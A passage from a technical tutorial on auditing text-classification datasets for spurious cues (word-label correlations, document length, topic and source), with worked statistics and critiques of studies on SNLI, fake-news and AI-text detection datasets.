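The **Benjamini–Hochberg procedure** is less strict. It sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank *k* whose p-value is at most *k* × 0.01/*m*, and flags the first *k* words. On average, no more than 1 per cent of the flagged words are false alarms, provided the tests are independent or positively related in certain ways. If the procedure flags 500 words, the cut-off is a p-value of 0.0005, or a z of about 3.3. The procedure is a sensible choice when a person will review the list anyway. B fails here too, because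 its exact p-value of 0.011 is above 0.01 before any correction.

Another safeguard is to check the flagged words on documents that weren't used to select them. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) did this in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* for FEVER, a dataset of claims to be checked against Wikipedia. They listed the ten two-word phrases with the highest LMI for refuted claims in the training set, such as "did not", "yet to" and "failed to", and looked them up in the separate development set. Words chosen for extreme values usually look less extreme on new data, but eight of these ten had a higher class share in the development set, partly because refuted claims make up more of that set. Even so, nine of the ten had class shares of at least 0.68 in both sets, far higher than chance selection would produce.

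The same check can also find no highly predictive phrases in a dataset. *Fool Me Twice* (2021) introduced a dataset of claims written by players of an online game, and none of its phrases was highly predictive in both the training and development sets. When a phrase is highly predictive in both sets, that rules out chance, but the association could still be a coincidence peculiar to that dataset.

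### Significance and effect size

C has the largest z of the three words but is almost useless for judging whether a single complaint is fabricated. A classifier that labelled every complaint containing C as fabricated would be right 52.5 per cent of the time. The z-statistic depends on both the size of a departure and the amount of data, so a high value means only that the departure is unlikely to be due to chance.

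Confidence intervals distinguish the strength of a word's link to a class from the certainty of that link. The 95 per cent intervals for class share are 0.518 to 0.532 for word C, 0.60 to 0.70 for word A, and 0.55 to nearly 1 for word B. C's link is clearly tiny and A's is clearly moderate, but B's could be anywhere from weak to nearly perfect.

However, effect size also depends on whether the auditor cares about the documents that contain the word or the whole collection. A rule that labels complaints with the word as fabricated and all others as genuine is right 51.0 per cent of the time with C and 50.1 per cent with A, since A occurs in so few complaints. A classifier that combines hundreds of words like C may therefore gain more accuracy from them than from a few words like A. But A poses the greater risk to a customer whose genuine complaint happens to contain it. No single ranking serves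 both purposes, so an audit should give the count, the class share with an interval and the corrected test result for each word.

### Why more data makes a bias easier to detect but no smaller

Gardner and colleagues use a simple model of how such links arise. Imagine a balanced supply of possible texts in which a word goes equally often with each of two labels. Whoever collects the dataset has a habit. When a text combines the word with the unwanted label, the collector rejects it with probability *r* and draws another. Out of 2*N* possible texts that contain the word,

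- *N* have the favoured label, and the collector keeps all of them;
- *N* have the unwanted label, and the collector keeps *N*(1 − *r*) of them.

The favoured label's share among the texts that remain is

*N* / (*N* + *N*(1 − *r*)) = 1/(2 − *r*).

The share is one half if the collector rejects no unwanted texts and 1 if the collector rejects all of them. C's share of 0.525 corresponds to a collector who rejects about one unwanted text in ten, and A's share of 0.65 to one who rejects nearly half.

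This formula does not include the number of texts, so collecting more of them in the same way reduces the uncertainty but does not change the expected share. The variance of a share based on *n* texts is p(1 − p)/*n*, which for p = 1/(2 − *r*) comes to (1 − *r*)/((2 − *r*)²*n*). Gardner and colleagues print this with the whole fraction (1 − *r*)/(2 − *r*)² squared, apparently by mistake, but their test uses the standard formula and the error does not affect the argument. An auditor should expect a z-statistic of √*n* × *r*/(2 − *r*). If the collector rejects one unwanted text in ten, the expected class share is 0.526 whether 400 or 40,000 texts contain the word, but the expected z rises from about 1 to about 10.

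Gardner and colleagues claim only that the results of many human habits look like those of rejection, not that people write or choose texts this way. They also consider hiring more writers, which helps when each writer has different habits, because those partly cancel out, but it cannot remove a habit that all the writers picked up from the same instructions.

The number of flagged words is a poor measure of a dataset's quality, because a larger dataset will have more of them even if its writers have the same habits. When Gardner and colleagues randomly cut SNLI to 24 per cent of its size, far fewer words were flagged. Every z-statistic should fall by about half in a sample of that size.

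### The sentence-pair datasets

SNLI's writers all received the same instructions. They saw a photo caption, called the premise, and wrote three new sentences, called hypotheses: one definitely true, one that might be true and one definitely not true. In principle, judging whether one sentence follows from another requires reading both. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, tested how well a classifier could predict the label from the hypothesis alone. They trained fastText, a simple classifier that uses words and two-word phrases. It reached an accuracy of 67.0 per cent on SNLI, where always choosing the most common label gives 34.3 per cent. On MNLI, it scored 53.9 per cent on texts of the same kinds as the training data and 52.3 per cent on other kinds, against about 35 per cent for the most common label.

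Gururangan and colleagues looked for words that revealed the labels by ranking words by PMI after adding 100 to every count. This heavy smoothing pulls the class shares of rare words towards the average. For the three words in the complaints, the shares become 0.60 for A, 0.525 for C and 0.519 for B, so A ranks first.

The resulting lists suggest how the writers worked:

- For **entailment**, they replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal", "guitar" with "instrument" and "beach" with "outdoors". They also replaced exact numbers with "some" or "at least".
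- For **neutral**, they added details that the caption did not settle, using words such as "tall", "sad" and "favorite", or gave a reason or purpose.
- For **contradiction**, they used "nobody" and "no", or chose something incompatible with almost any caption. "Sleeping" contradicts any activity. "Cat" was probably common because so many of the photographs showed dogs.

The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits. Their example caption described two dogs running through a field, and it was paired with "There are animals outdoors" as the true sentence and a neutral one about puppies running "to catch a stick". But the top five words for contradiction each occurred in at most 3.2 per cent of SNLI's contradictions and 7.6 per cent of MNLI's, so the classifier's success must come from many small habits together.

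Hypothesis length also differed across classes in SNLI. The median neutral hypothesis had nine tokens, while 60 per cent of entailed ones had seven or fewer. About half of the hypotheses with twelve or more tokens were neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer were entailments. One reason may be that writers produced true sentences by deleting words from the caption that served as the premise. Every word of the hypothesis also appeared in the premise in 8.8 per cent of entailment pairs, compared with 0.2 per cent of other pairs. Length was less informative in MNLI, which draws on more varied texts.

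Gururangan and colleagues split the test sets into "easy" pairs, which fastText had classified correctly from the hypothesis alone, and "hard" pairs, which it had not. They then tested three models that took both sentences as input. The best scored 93.4 per cent on SNLI's easy pairs and 72.7 per cent on its hard pairs. On MNLI, the scores were 87.6 and 64.1 per cent. They concluded that the models relied heavily on cues in the hypothesis. That is plausible, but the split alone does not prove it, because the hard pairs probably include more ambiguous and mislabelled cases, which would be hard for any model.

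They also warned against deleting the easy examples. If a developer removes every contradiction that contains "no", the word becomes a cue for the neutral and entailed pairs that still contain it.

Three years later, Gardner and colleagues applied the z-statistic to SNLI, with p₀ set to one third because there are three labels. They plotted each of 28,000 words by its number of occurrences and its class share, and drew the curve above which a Bonferroni-corrected test at 0.01 flags a word. A PMI cut-off would be a horizontal line, because PMI ignores frequency. The curve falls towards one third as words become more common, so the test flagged many frequent words that a horizontal line would miss. The words most strongly linked to neutral were "for" and "to", and the top word for entailment was "there". "For" and "to" probably reflect the habit of adding purposes that Gururangan and colleagues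 had described. Like C, each of these words carries little information but appears in many sentences.

### Audits of later datasets

Creators of new datasets soon began to publish such audits as evidence of quality. The results depend heavily on how much data the test uses.

In *CKBP v2*, Fang, Do and colleagues (2023) audited about 5,000 statements of everyday cause and effect that experts had judged plausible or implausible. Only about 22 per cent were plausible, so they sensibly replaced p₀ = 1/2 with each label's overall share. They ignored words with fewer than 20 uses, applied the Bonferroni correction at 0.01 and flagged 83 of 3,852 words, which they called relatively few. But the set was so small that the test would have missed most departures from the overall shares. At these settings, the test would flag a word with 50 uses as linked to plausible statements only if about 48 per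 cent of those uses were in plausible statements, more than twice the normal rate. A word found only in implausible statements needed at least about 75 uses to be flagged. The 3,852 words also appear to include those too rare for the test, so 83 is a larger fraction of the words that could have been flagged.

In *JAMP*, Sugimoto, Onoe and Yanaka (2023) used the test while building their dataset. Jamp contains Japanese inference problems about time, which a program generates by filling in templates. Whenever a word correlated with a label, they changed the vocabulary or the templates, and in the end only one word, a common past-tense verb form, was slightly above the line. An audit is more useful at this stage than after the dataset is finished, because the problems it finds can still be fixed. Their comparison with an older English dataset, Temporal NLI, is less convincing. Many of that dataset's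 words were above the line, but the audit used 100,000 of its examples, compared with 9,750 for Jamp. A word with the same relative frequency and class share would have a z-statistic 3.2 times as large in the bigger sample.

Gardner and colleagues made a fairer comparison when they tested a method that filters SNLI down to the pairs a model finds ambiguous during training. These pairs had far fewer flagged words than a random sample of the same size. Because the sizes matched, the difference cannot be due to the test's statistical power.

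Small edits made by hand can remove the link between a word and a label, depending on how often the edits change the correct label. If the label changes about half the time, the word's old link should disappear. In a set of edited yes-or-no questions, the typical rate of label changes was 0.43, and almost no words were still flagged. In a set of edited film reviews, every edit reversed the label, and the edited reviews had as many flagged words as the originals.

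LMI has remained popular for fact-checking datasets. *FaVIQ* (2021), whose claims come from questions people really asked, reports no obvious negations among its top phrases. *AmbiFC* (2021) reports that turning questions into claims introduced the cue "there is" into about 10 per cent of its examples, where supported claims outnumbered refuted ones by roughly 72 to 28.

### Choices that change the result

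Two auditors can apply the same formula to the same dataset and flag different words because they may differ on what counts as a word or as one observation.

Tokenisation determines which cues an audit can find. Gardner and colleagues split SNLI at spaces and removed punctuation. This works for English but would turn a whole Japanese sentence into one "word", so Sugimoto and colleagues used a program that finds word boundaries. Splitting at spaces also discards the spaces, so a word list would have missed the leftover whitespace described in *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, which recommends that dataset makers standardise such formatting before release.

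Splitting words into pieces can create false matches. Chen (2024) repeated the SNLI audit in *No More Distractions* and found "cat" among the top cues, but in one of the examples for it, the word in the text was "catch". Chen also pooled premises and hypotheses. Each SNLI premise appears with all three labels, so its words are balanced across classes by design, and pooling dilutes any link between words and labels in the hypotheses.

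**Stop words** are very common words, such as "the" and "for", that many programs delete before counting. Chen deleted them, so "for", "to" and "there" could not appear in the ranking, and "sleeping" ranked first with a z of about 80. Standard English stop lists often include "no" and "not", and deleting those would hide the best-known cue in this kind of dataset. Monroe and colleagues likewise object to deleting "her", which matters in a debate on abortion. They argue that stop words dominate some rankings because they are frequent, and that the remedy is a measure that accounts for frequency.

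**Repeated words** inflate the evidence if the auditor counts every occurrence, as Gardner and colleagues did. This matters little for short sentences but can mislead in longer documents. Suppose each of the ten complaints containing B uses it five times. Counting occurrences gives 45 out of 50, and z rises from 2.5 to 5.7, well above the threshold, although there are still only ten labelled documents. Counting each word once per document avoids this, though longer documents will still contain more different words.

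Near-duplicates have the same effect. If the dataset contains four slightly reworded copies of each of those ten complaints, B is in 36 fabricated complaints out of 40 and z is 5.1. An auditor should remove copies before testing, or count each group of related texts once. A prolific writer with a favourite word causes a similar problem, because that writer's texts are not independent observations either.

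**Words that occur in only one class** have an infinite odds ratio. In the smaller collection of 1,000 complaints, "Sandra", the help-desk worker's name, was in 30 genuine complaints and no fabricated ones. The usual remedy is to add a small number to each cell, but the result depends heavily on which number is used. Adding 0.5 gives an odds ratio of 65, and adding 1 gives 33. The evidence for a link is still strong, with a p-value below one in a billion on Fisher's exact test, so it is better to report the raw counts and the test result than an adjusted ratio.

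Such words are also worth checking in context before they are dismissed as accidents. In the Senate speeches on abortion, only Democrats used "bankruptcy", because a Democratic senator had proposed an amendment to stop people who protested at abortion clinics from escaping their fines by declaring bankruptcy.

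## Document length as a cue

In many datasets, the documents of one class are longer than those of another. Neutral hypotheses in SNLI are longer than entailed ones, and the parcel company's genuine complaints average 140 words, compared with 85 for the fabricated ones. The same gap can arise in the data used to train reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during its training and can learn to favour long ones. A text classifier can infer a document's length from the text, even though length isn't a separate input.

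### How a model can read length

A bag-of-words classifier can detect a document's length by adding up its inputs. With raw word counts, the sum is the length. TF-IDF scales each document's values so that their squares add up to 1, but the sum of the values still tends to grow with length. If a document has *k* different words with equal values, each value is 1/√*k* after scaling, and together they add up to √*k*. A classifier that puts the same small positive weight on every word therefore gives a document with 100 different words twice the score of one with 25.

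BERT and its relatives get information about length more directly. They add a position-dependent vector to each token, because otherwise the network could not distinguish one word order from another. They also place a marker at the end of every text. In a 300-token document, this marker is at position 300, so a single token reveals the length. In *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results* (2021), a simple model estimated the number of words in a sentence from the average of BERT's token vectors. The tokens that end a sentence contributed most to the estimate. They kept their position information, although such information generally fades in the later layers.

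Averaging the token vectors, a common way to get one vector for a whole document, does not remove length either. BERT's start and end markers make up 2 per cent of the average for a 100-token document but only 0.7 per cent for a 300-token one. The size of the average changes too. If the token vectors were independent draws with mean μ and total variance σ², the expected squared size of an average of *N* of them would be

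|μ|² + σ²/*N*.

With |μ|² = 1 and σ² = 100, this is 2 for 100 tokens and 1.33 for 300. Real tokens are not independent, so the size of the average is only a rough guide to length. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) reports that when the vectors of long texts bunch closely together, the main cause is shifts in meaning, not length itself. Still, researchers have long treated length as something a document vector may contain. *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks* (2016) proposed training a classifier to recover length from the vector alone, as one of three basic tests of what such vectors encode.

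Padding can also reveal length, usually through a programming mistake. Programs process documents in batches and fill up the shorter ones with dummy tokens, which the model is supposed to ignore. If the program includes them in the average, the average for a 100-token document padded to 300 tokens is two-thirds padding. But Grunenwald and colleagues left the padding out of their averages, and their classifiers still used length.

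Truncation removes differences in length among documents that exceed the input limit. Many BERT-family models accept at most 512 tokens, and developers often set a lower limit to save time. With a limit of 512, documents of 600 and 900 tokens become inputs of the same length, while documents of 100 and 300 tokens still differ. A truncated document also tends to stop mid-sentence, which may allow the model to distinguish it from a complete one.

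### Checking a dataset for a length cue

The first check is to plot the lengths in each class, counted in the model's own tokens and after any truncation. The means alone don't show how well length separates the classes, because that also depends on the spread. If the lengths of the parcel company's complaints follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 words in each class, the gap between 140 and 85 words gives an AUC of 0.97 for length alone. With a standard deviation of 40 words, the AUC is 0.83. Length can also separate classes that have the same mean. If every genuine complaint had about 140 words, while half of the fabricated ones had 40 and half had 240, both classes would average 140, but length would separate them perfectly.

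The usual second check, the AUC of length as a score, also misses that last case. A fabricated complaint would be longer than a genuine one half the time, so the AUC would be 0.5, no better than chance. An auditor should therefore also train a length-only classifier that can treat short, medium and long documents separately, such as a small decision tree, and test it on held-out documents.

If length predicts the class, the auditor can build a subset in which the classes have similar lengths. Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026), in *Detecting the Machine*, did this for two collections of human and AI-written answers to questions. They paired human answers with AI answers whose word counts were within 20 per cent of theirs, and kept about 99 per cent of one collection and 95 per cent of the other. That window is fairly wide, since every AI answer could still be 15 per cent longer than its match.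 Rerunning the length-only classifier on the matched set would show how much of the cue is left.

Baidya and colleagues matched their data before training, which shows how well a model can do without the cue. To find out whether an existing model relied on the cue, an auditor can test it on a matched subset instead.

Truncating documents can help check whether a model relies on length, if the limit is low enough. Cutting every complaint to 50 words equalises the lengths only if the auditor also removes complaints with fewer than 50 words. Truncation also discards most of the text, so a drop in the score may mean that the model has lost useful content. Comparing the score with one from a second cut, taken from a random part of each document, shows whether the opening words matter.

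The most informative check on a trained model is to plot its accuracy against length within each true class. If the model uses length as a shortcut, accuracy rises with length in the class that had longer documents in training and falls in the other. For the parcel company, the most common errors would be short genuine complaints and long fabricated ones. Accuracy may also rise with length in both classes without any shortcut, because longer documents usually contain more evidence.

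### How length distorts word counts

A gap in length also contaminates the word statistics of the previous section. Suppose that a word makes up one token in 1,000 in both classes, so that it has no real link with either. The probability that a document of *n* tokens contains it at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^*n*,

if each token is an independent draw. This comes to 9.5 per cent for 100 tokens and 25.9 per cent for 300. If one class consists of 100-token documents and an equally large class of 300-token documents, the longer class supplies 25.9/(9.5 + 25.9), or about 73 per cent, of the documents containing the word. With 5,000 documents in each class, the z-statistic is 19.5, far above any corrected threshold. An auditor who didn't know about the difference in length would flag thousands of ordinary words as cues for the longer class.

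The distortion is largest for rary words, whose class share approaches the longer class's share of all tokens, 75 per cent. A word that makes up one token in 50 has a class share of only 53 per cent, because it appears in 87 per cent of the short documents and nearly all of the long ones. In real texts, a word that occurs once in a document is likely to occur there again, which weakens the effect but does not remove it. In SNLI, words such as "for" and "to" could be linked to the neutral label partly because neutral hypotheses are longer.

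One correction is to compare rates per token. In the example, the word appears 1,500 times in the longer class's 1.5 million tokens and 500 times in the shorter class's 500,000 tokens, so both rates are one per 1,000. The equivalent step in a z-test is to replace the expected share of 0.5 with 0.75. The log-odds method of Monroe and colleagues already makes this correction, because it divides by the total number of words in each class. But rates count every repetition, so a few documents that use a word many times can again look like strong evidence.

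Rates also mislead for words that occur once in a document whatever its length. If every complaint opens with "Dear", the word's rate is 10 per 1,000 tokens in 100-token complaints and 3.3 in 300-token ones, so it looks like a cue for the class with shorter complaints. Counting the documents that contain the word avoids this error, since every complaint contains it.

Length matching avoids both problems. The auditor can sort documents into narrow length bands, compare the classes only within each band, and combine the results. Drawing a random stretch of 100 tokens from every document also works for ordinary words, although most stretches from long documents would miss the "Dear". If a word remains linked to a class after matching, length does not explain the link.

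### Experiments that planted a length cue

Baillargeon and Lamontagne ran the main controlled study of length in BERT-family models, *Assessing the Impact of Sequence Length Learning on Classification Tasks* (2023). They had encountered the problem in their work on insurance, where the files of very costly claims differ in length from ordinary ones. To reproduce it with public data, they removed training examples until the classes no longer overlapped in length. From a set of Yelp reviews, for example, they kept only negative reviews longer than 127 tokens and positive reviews shorter than that. They did the same with Amazon reviews, MNLI, and QNLI (a set of questions paired with possible answers).

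They fine-tuned RoBERTa on each altered set and tested it on three sets: the original test set, a "gap" set with the same length pattern as the training data, and a "reverse" set with the opposite pattern. A model trained on the unaltered Yelp reviews scored 97.6, 98.0 and 97.1 per cent on these sets, so the reverse set was not inherently harder. After training on the altered data, RoBERTa scored 100 per cent on the gap set in all four tasks. On the reverse set, it scored 0 per cent in three tasks and 13.3 per cent in MNLI, so it had almost completely ignored the meaning of the texts.

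Baillargeon and Lamontagne then let the classes overlap in length to different degrees. These are the accuracies for Yelp:

| Overlap in length between the classes | Original test | Gap test | Reverse test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88% (unaltered) | 98% | 98% | 97% |
| 80% | 94% | 99% | 89% |
| 50% | 75% | 99% | 43% |
| 25% | 64% | 100% | 19% |
| 0% | 56% | 100% | 0% |

The gap test is most like an ordinary random split, and its score rises slightly as the model gets worse. The Amazon reviews were more sensitive, and an overlap of 80 per cent was enough to reduce accuracy on the reverse test from 94 to 77 per cent. These percentages may not carry over to other datasets, because the altered sets had sharp cut-offs. The length of any review outside the overlap determined its label, whereas natural differences in length are usually more gradual.

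To find where the model learns length, they trained one part of RoBERTa at a time. Training only the 12 encoder layers gave the full effect, with 100 per cent on the gap test and 0 on the reverse test. Training only the output layers gave 98 and 51 per cent, so the pretrained network's summary of a document must already contain usable information about its length. Training only the embedding layer, which holds the token and position vectors, gave about 55 per cent on every test, so the model had learned neither length nor sentiment. This surprised them, but it does not rule out a role for position vectors, since the encoder may well use those learned in pretraining to detect length.

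The effect was nearly identical in a larger version of RoBERTa and in two other models, Electra and BigBird. Each result comes from a single training run, though most of the differences are far too large to be due to chance.

Baillargeon and Lamontagne got the best results from the simplest remedy, which was to remove every review whose length fell outside the overlap between the classes. In the version with 25 per cent overlap, this raised accuracy on the original Yelp test from 64.5 to 97.5 per cent. The method can't be used if the classes don't overlap at all. They also used RoBERTa to insert words into the short reviews and condense the long ones. This raised accuracy to 79.1 per cent in the same version but lowered it from 94.4 to 86.6 per cent in the version with 80 per cent overlap, perhaps because the edits damaged the text.

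*In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases* (Schoch and Ji, 2025) extends this result to larger language models. Schoch and Ji fine-tuned five models with 2.7 to 8 billion parameters on 200 examples and, separately, gave them 16 labelled examples in the prompt. They chose the shortest examples of one class and the longest of the other, then measured each class's accuracy on test documents in six length bands. With both methods, accuracy fell on documents whose length was unlike that of their class's examples, as expected if the models used length as a shortcut.

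With examples in the prompt, the effect generally appeared from about eight examples and grew with more. It did not vary consistently with model size in a family of models from 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters. On HANS, the test set for the word-overlap shortcut, an average difference of about three tokens between the classes was enough to produce the effect, although the sentences there are short. Schoch and Ji also found that they could counteract a length bias from fine-tuning by putting examples with the opposite length pattern in the prompt. The longest and shortest examples of a class may differ in content as well as length, so content could explain some of the effect.

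Experiments by Grunenwald and colleagues suggest that unreliable labels make a classifier rely more on length. In addition to the film descriptions, whose length correlated with genre, they built a set of news articles whose length correlated with one of four topics. They trained only the final layer of their classifier and tested it on data with these correlations reversed. With correct training labels, accuracy was 54.2 per cent for films, where guessing gives 50, and 75.4 per cent for news, where guessing gives 25. When they made 20 per cent of the training labels wrong, accuracy fell to 20.0 per cent for films and 42.2 per cent for news. Wrong labels weaken the link between content and class, so length becomes relatively more useful to the model. The wording of a news article probably reveals its topic more clearly than a description reveals a film's genre, which would explain why the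 news classifier relied less on length.

### Length and topic in human and AI stories

Classes can differ in length without a classifier using that difference. Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026), in *StoryScope*, collected 10,272 short stories by human authors and had five AI models write stories from prompts based on them. A language model described each story by its narrative features, such as whether it uses flashbacks or states its moral. A classifier using only these features separated human from AI stories with a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two classes) of 93.2 per cent. But the human stories in the test set were longer, with a median of 4,973 words compared with 3,355 for the AI stories.

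Russell and colleagues first trained a logistic regression on word count alone. Its macro F1 was 55.9 per cent, compared with about 45 for labelling every story as AI-written. This score probably understates how much length reveals, because the AI stories lie on both sides of the human median. Claude and GPT stories had medians above 6,000 words, while those from the other three models had medians of 3,000 or less. The regression can only make the predicted probability that a story is human rise or fall with length, so a classifier that treated bands of length separately might do better.

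In a second, stronger check, they divided the human stories into ten bands by length and sampled AI stories to match, which gave 1,377 stories of each kind, with median lengths of 4,973 and 4,951 words. Without retraining, the classifier again scored 93.2 per cent. If it had relied heavily on length, its score should have dropped.

The two figures are not quite comparable, because F1 depends on the ratio of AI to human stories, which was five to one in the full test set and one to one in the matched set. The F1 for human stories rose from 0.886 to 0.929 after matching, while the F1 for AI stories must have fallen. Balanced accuracy, the average share of each class that the classifier gets right, does not depend on the ratio, and it was 93.2 per cent on both sets. The matched set probably also contains a larger share of stories by Claude and GPT, since these two models wrote at human length.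 If their stories are easier to detect than those of the other models, this could have hidden a small loss in accuracy. Matching each AI model's stories separately would show whether it did. Within the matched set, macro F1 was 91.6 per cent for short stories, 94.3 for medium ones and 93.7 for long ones, so a large effect of length is unlikely.

Russell and colleagues checked topic by having another language model assign each story to a category used by booksellers. They found no significant differences in accuracy among the six categories with at least 20 test prompts (p = 0.46). This shows that the classifier works about equally well across common genres, but not whether it uses topic as a cue. The dataset's design protects better against a topic cue, since every AI story has a human counterpart with the same premise.

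### The Urdu fake-news case

Haroon (2026), in *When Benchmarks Mislead*, attributes a much more severe failure to length. In Ax-to-Grind, a collection of about 10,000 Urdu news articles, the fake articles average 117 words and the real ones 35, a ratio of 3.4. Haroon fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa, on this collection, and it reached an F1 of 0.929 on held-out Ax-to-Grind articles. On Notri-Fact, a second Urdu collection that is half fake and half real, the model labelled 13,350 of 13,388 articles (99.7 per cent) fake. A model trained on Notri-Fact and tested on Ax-to-Grind did much better, with 77.3 per cent accuracy.

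Haroon's explanation is that the first model had learned to label long articles fake. Articles in Notri-Fact average 160 to 170 words in both classes, so such a model would label them all fake. Length therefore doesn't help separate the classes in Notri-Fact, which would explain why the model trained on it had to learn cues that transfer better.

This is plausible, but the ratio of 3.4 exaggerates the length difference in the model's input. Half of the articles in Ax-to-Grind have 39 tokens or fewer, and only 5 per cent have more than 545, so a few very long articles account for much of the gap between the means. Typical fake and real articles may be much closer in length, and the model received only the first 256 tokens of each article. However, an average Notri-Fact article is longer than about nine-tenths of the articles in Ax-to-Grind. The model had few training examples of that length,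 and most of them were probably fake.

Haroon tested the role of length by cutting every article in Ax-to-Grind to 50 words and training again. F1 fell only from 0.929 to 0.922, which Haroon takes as a sign that length had inflated the original score only slightly. The test cannot support that conclusion, because a model could still use length to tell real articles from fake ones. Real articles average 35 words, so many are still shorter than 50 after the cut, while every long fake article now has exactly 50 words and may break off mid-sentence. A fair test would use a much lower limit and drop any articles shorter than that.

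The two collections differ in more than length. Ax-to-Grind takes its real articles from newspaper and news channel websites and its fake ones from fact-checking sites and social media. Its most frequent words concern politics, while Notri-Fact has a lot of cricket and entertainment. Notri-Fact also joins each headline to the body of its article. Any of these differences could make a whole collection unlike the training data and push nearly all the predictions into one class. Haroon argues that such an extreme result is possible only if the model follows a single rule unrelated to meaning, but near-constant predictions are not enough to identify that rule.

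A more direct test would be to shorten the Notri-Fact articles to about 35 words and run the same model on them. Many predictions should change from fake to real if length caused the failure, while most should stay the same if topic or source caused it. Haroon did not run this test, so length remains a plausible but unproven cause.

The reported scores also contain errors. Haroon gives the macro F1 of the failed transfer as 0.005, which is impossible for these predictions. A model that labels everything fake on balanced data has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1 for the fake class, which gives an F1 of 0.67. Its F1 for the real class is 0, so the average is 0.33. The published counts and accuracy give a macro F1 of about 0.34 and an F1 of about 0.005 for the real class alone, so Haroon may have printed the latter by mistake. The transfer did still fail, since the model was right only 50.1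 per cent of the time.

Haroon extends the explanation to two other tasks, where it fits less well. Haroon argues that a model trained on ironic and ordinary tweets failed on longer forum posts because it had learned length as a sign of sarcasm. But the two kinds of tweet average 13.8 and 13.7 words, so the model had almost no difference in length to learn from. The result is also in doubt. Haroon reports in the results section that repeated runs all collapsed to one class, but writes in the discussion and the list of limitations that a technical error prevented the experiment from being completed.

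The other task is English fake news. A model trained on WELFake, a mixture of articles from four sources, failed on ISOT, whose real articles all come from Reuters. Haroon suggests that the difference in length between WELFake's fake and real articles (893 words against 679 on average) contributed. But the model's input was cut to the first 256 tokens, roughly 175 words, which removed most of that difference. A model trained on ISOT also failed on WELFake, and length has even less to do with that failure because ISOT's fake and real articles are nearly equally long. Haroon attributes it to the model having learned to recognise the style of Reuters.

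## Topic and source as cues

In the parcel company's first audit table, 70 per cent of the genuine complaints were about lost or late parcels, and 70 per cent of the fabricated ones were about billing. A classifier can detect this difference from hundreds of ordinary words, such as "invoice", "charged", "depot" and "driver", so deleting a few of them will not remove the cue. Source is a closely related cue, because the publisher, website or archive a document comes from affects its topic, phrasing and layout.

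### How classes come to differ in topic

Classes often differ in topic because their texts come from different sources. In many fake-news datasets, the genuine articles come from one news agency and the fake ones from a group of websites that cover other subjects. Dates can have the same effect. If the parcel company's genuine complaints come from a year with a postal strike and the fabricated ones from the following spring, "strike" becomes a cue for genuine complaints.

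Annotators can create a topic cue even when all the documents come from one place. Suppose one employee labels the billing complaints and another labels the depot complaints, and the first is quicker to suspect fraud. Billing complaints will then be labeled "fabricated" more often, even if they are just as honest as the others.

Search terms matter most when one class is rare. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, cite an estimate that only 0.1 to 3 per cent of tweets are abusive. A random sample would contain too few abusive tweets, so researchers search for subjects that attract abuse, and the abusive class ends up full of tweets about those subjects.

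### Checking for a topic or source cue

The first check is to count how many documents of each class fall under each topic. For the parcel company, the counts might be:

| Topic | Genuine | Fabricated | Fabricated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost or late parcels | 350 | 75 | 18% |
| Billing | 75 | 350 | 82% |
| Other | 75 | 75 | 50% |

Topic labels can come from existing metadata, from people who read the documents, or from a program that groups documents with similar words. The program's groups may not match topics, because documents can share words for other reasons. For example, a group may contain everything one publisher wrote, whatever the subject.

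The second check is to train a classifier on the topic label alone. Here it would label every billing complaint fabricated and every complaint about a lost parcel genuine, and guess the rest. Its accuracy would be about 0.78 and its AUC 0.82. A low score would not rule out topic as a cue, since broad labels miss finer differences in subject. For example, genuine billing complaints might concern customs charges, while the fabricated ones concern double payments.

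The third check is to score the full classifier separately within each topic. An auditor should report AUC or balanced accuracy for this check, because plain accuracy can mislead. A model that uses only the topic calls every billing complaint fabricated and is right about 82 per cent of the time. Its AUC within that topic is only 0.5, because it gives every billing complaint the same score. Similar accuracy across topics, as the genre check on StoryScope found, therefore doesn't show whether a classifier relies on topic.

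A harder test is to hold out a whole topic or source. The company could train on complaints about lost parcels and other matters, then test on billing. The held-out topic must contain both classes. If every source supplies only one class, the auditor has to hold out at least one source from each class, which makes it hard to tell which change caused any drop in the score.

Finally, the auditor should read a sample of the flagged words in context, because a frequency table cannot distinguish differences in topic from traces of a source. If both classes use "refund" in the same way but one uses it more often, the cause is probably topic. If one class uses "image" mainly in photo credits, the word is a trace of the website the text came from.

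### Early cases: abusive tweets and native languages

Wiegand and colleagues compared six datasets of abusive language. Their main example was 16,165 tweets that other researchers had collected using search terms. Many of the sexist tweets attacked female football commentators, so "commentator", "football" and "announcer" were among the ten words with the highest PMI for abuse. In a second Twitter dataset, which was closer to a random sample, the top ten were nearly all insults and swear words.

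Wiegand and colleagues trained fastText on the first dataset and ran it on 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport. It classified 70 per cent of them as abusive, but a manual check found that at most 5 per cent were. Removing 25 topic words from the dataset lowered F1 from 80.5 to 74.7 per cent, and removing the 17 search terms instead lowered it to 76.3 per cent. When they tested the original classifier on the other five datasets, F1 was between 53.0 and 61.7 per cent.

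Authorship was also a problem. Two authors had written more than 70 per cent of the sexist tweets, and one had written 99 per cent of the racist ones, so a classifier could have learned to recognise these three people. Limiting the number of tweets per author would prevent this.

In *Topics to Avoid*, Kumar, Wintner and colleagues (2019) studied classifiers that guess a writer's native language from English text. Such classifiers are meant to rely on grammar and usage, such as mistakes with prepositions. They trained a neural network on Reddit posts by speakers of ten languages, taken from forums about Europe. Its accuracy was 52.5 per cent on new posts from those forums and 25.7 per cent on posts from unrelated forums, where guessing would give 10 per cent. The words most strongly linked to each language were mostly names of countries, cities and politicians. When Kumar and colleagues masked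 the 20 strongest of these words in the test posts, accuracy on the forums about Europe fell to 32.8 per cent.

Part of that fall came from the masking itself, because the network had been trained only on unmasked text. A network trained on masked posts reached 38.7 per cent. The remaining loss of about 14 points is a better estimate of how much the names contributed.

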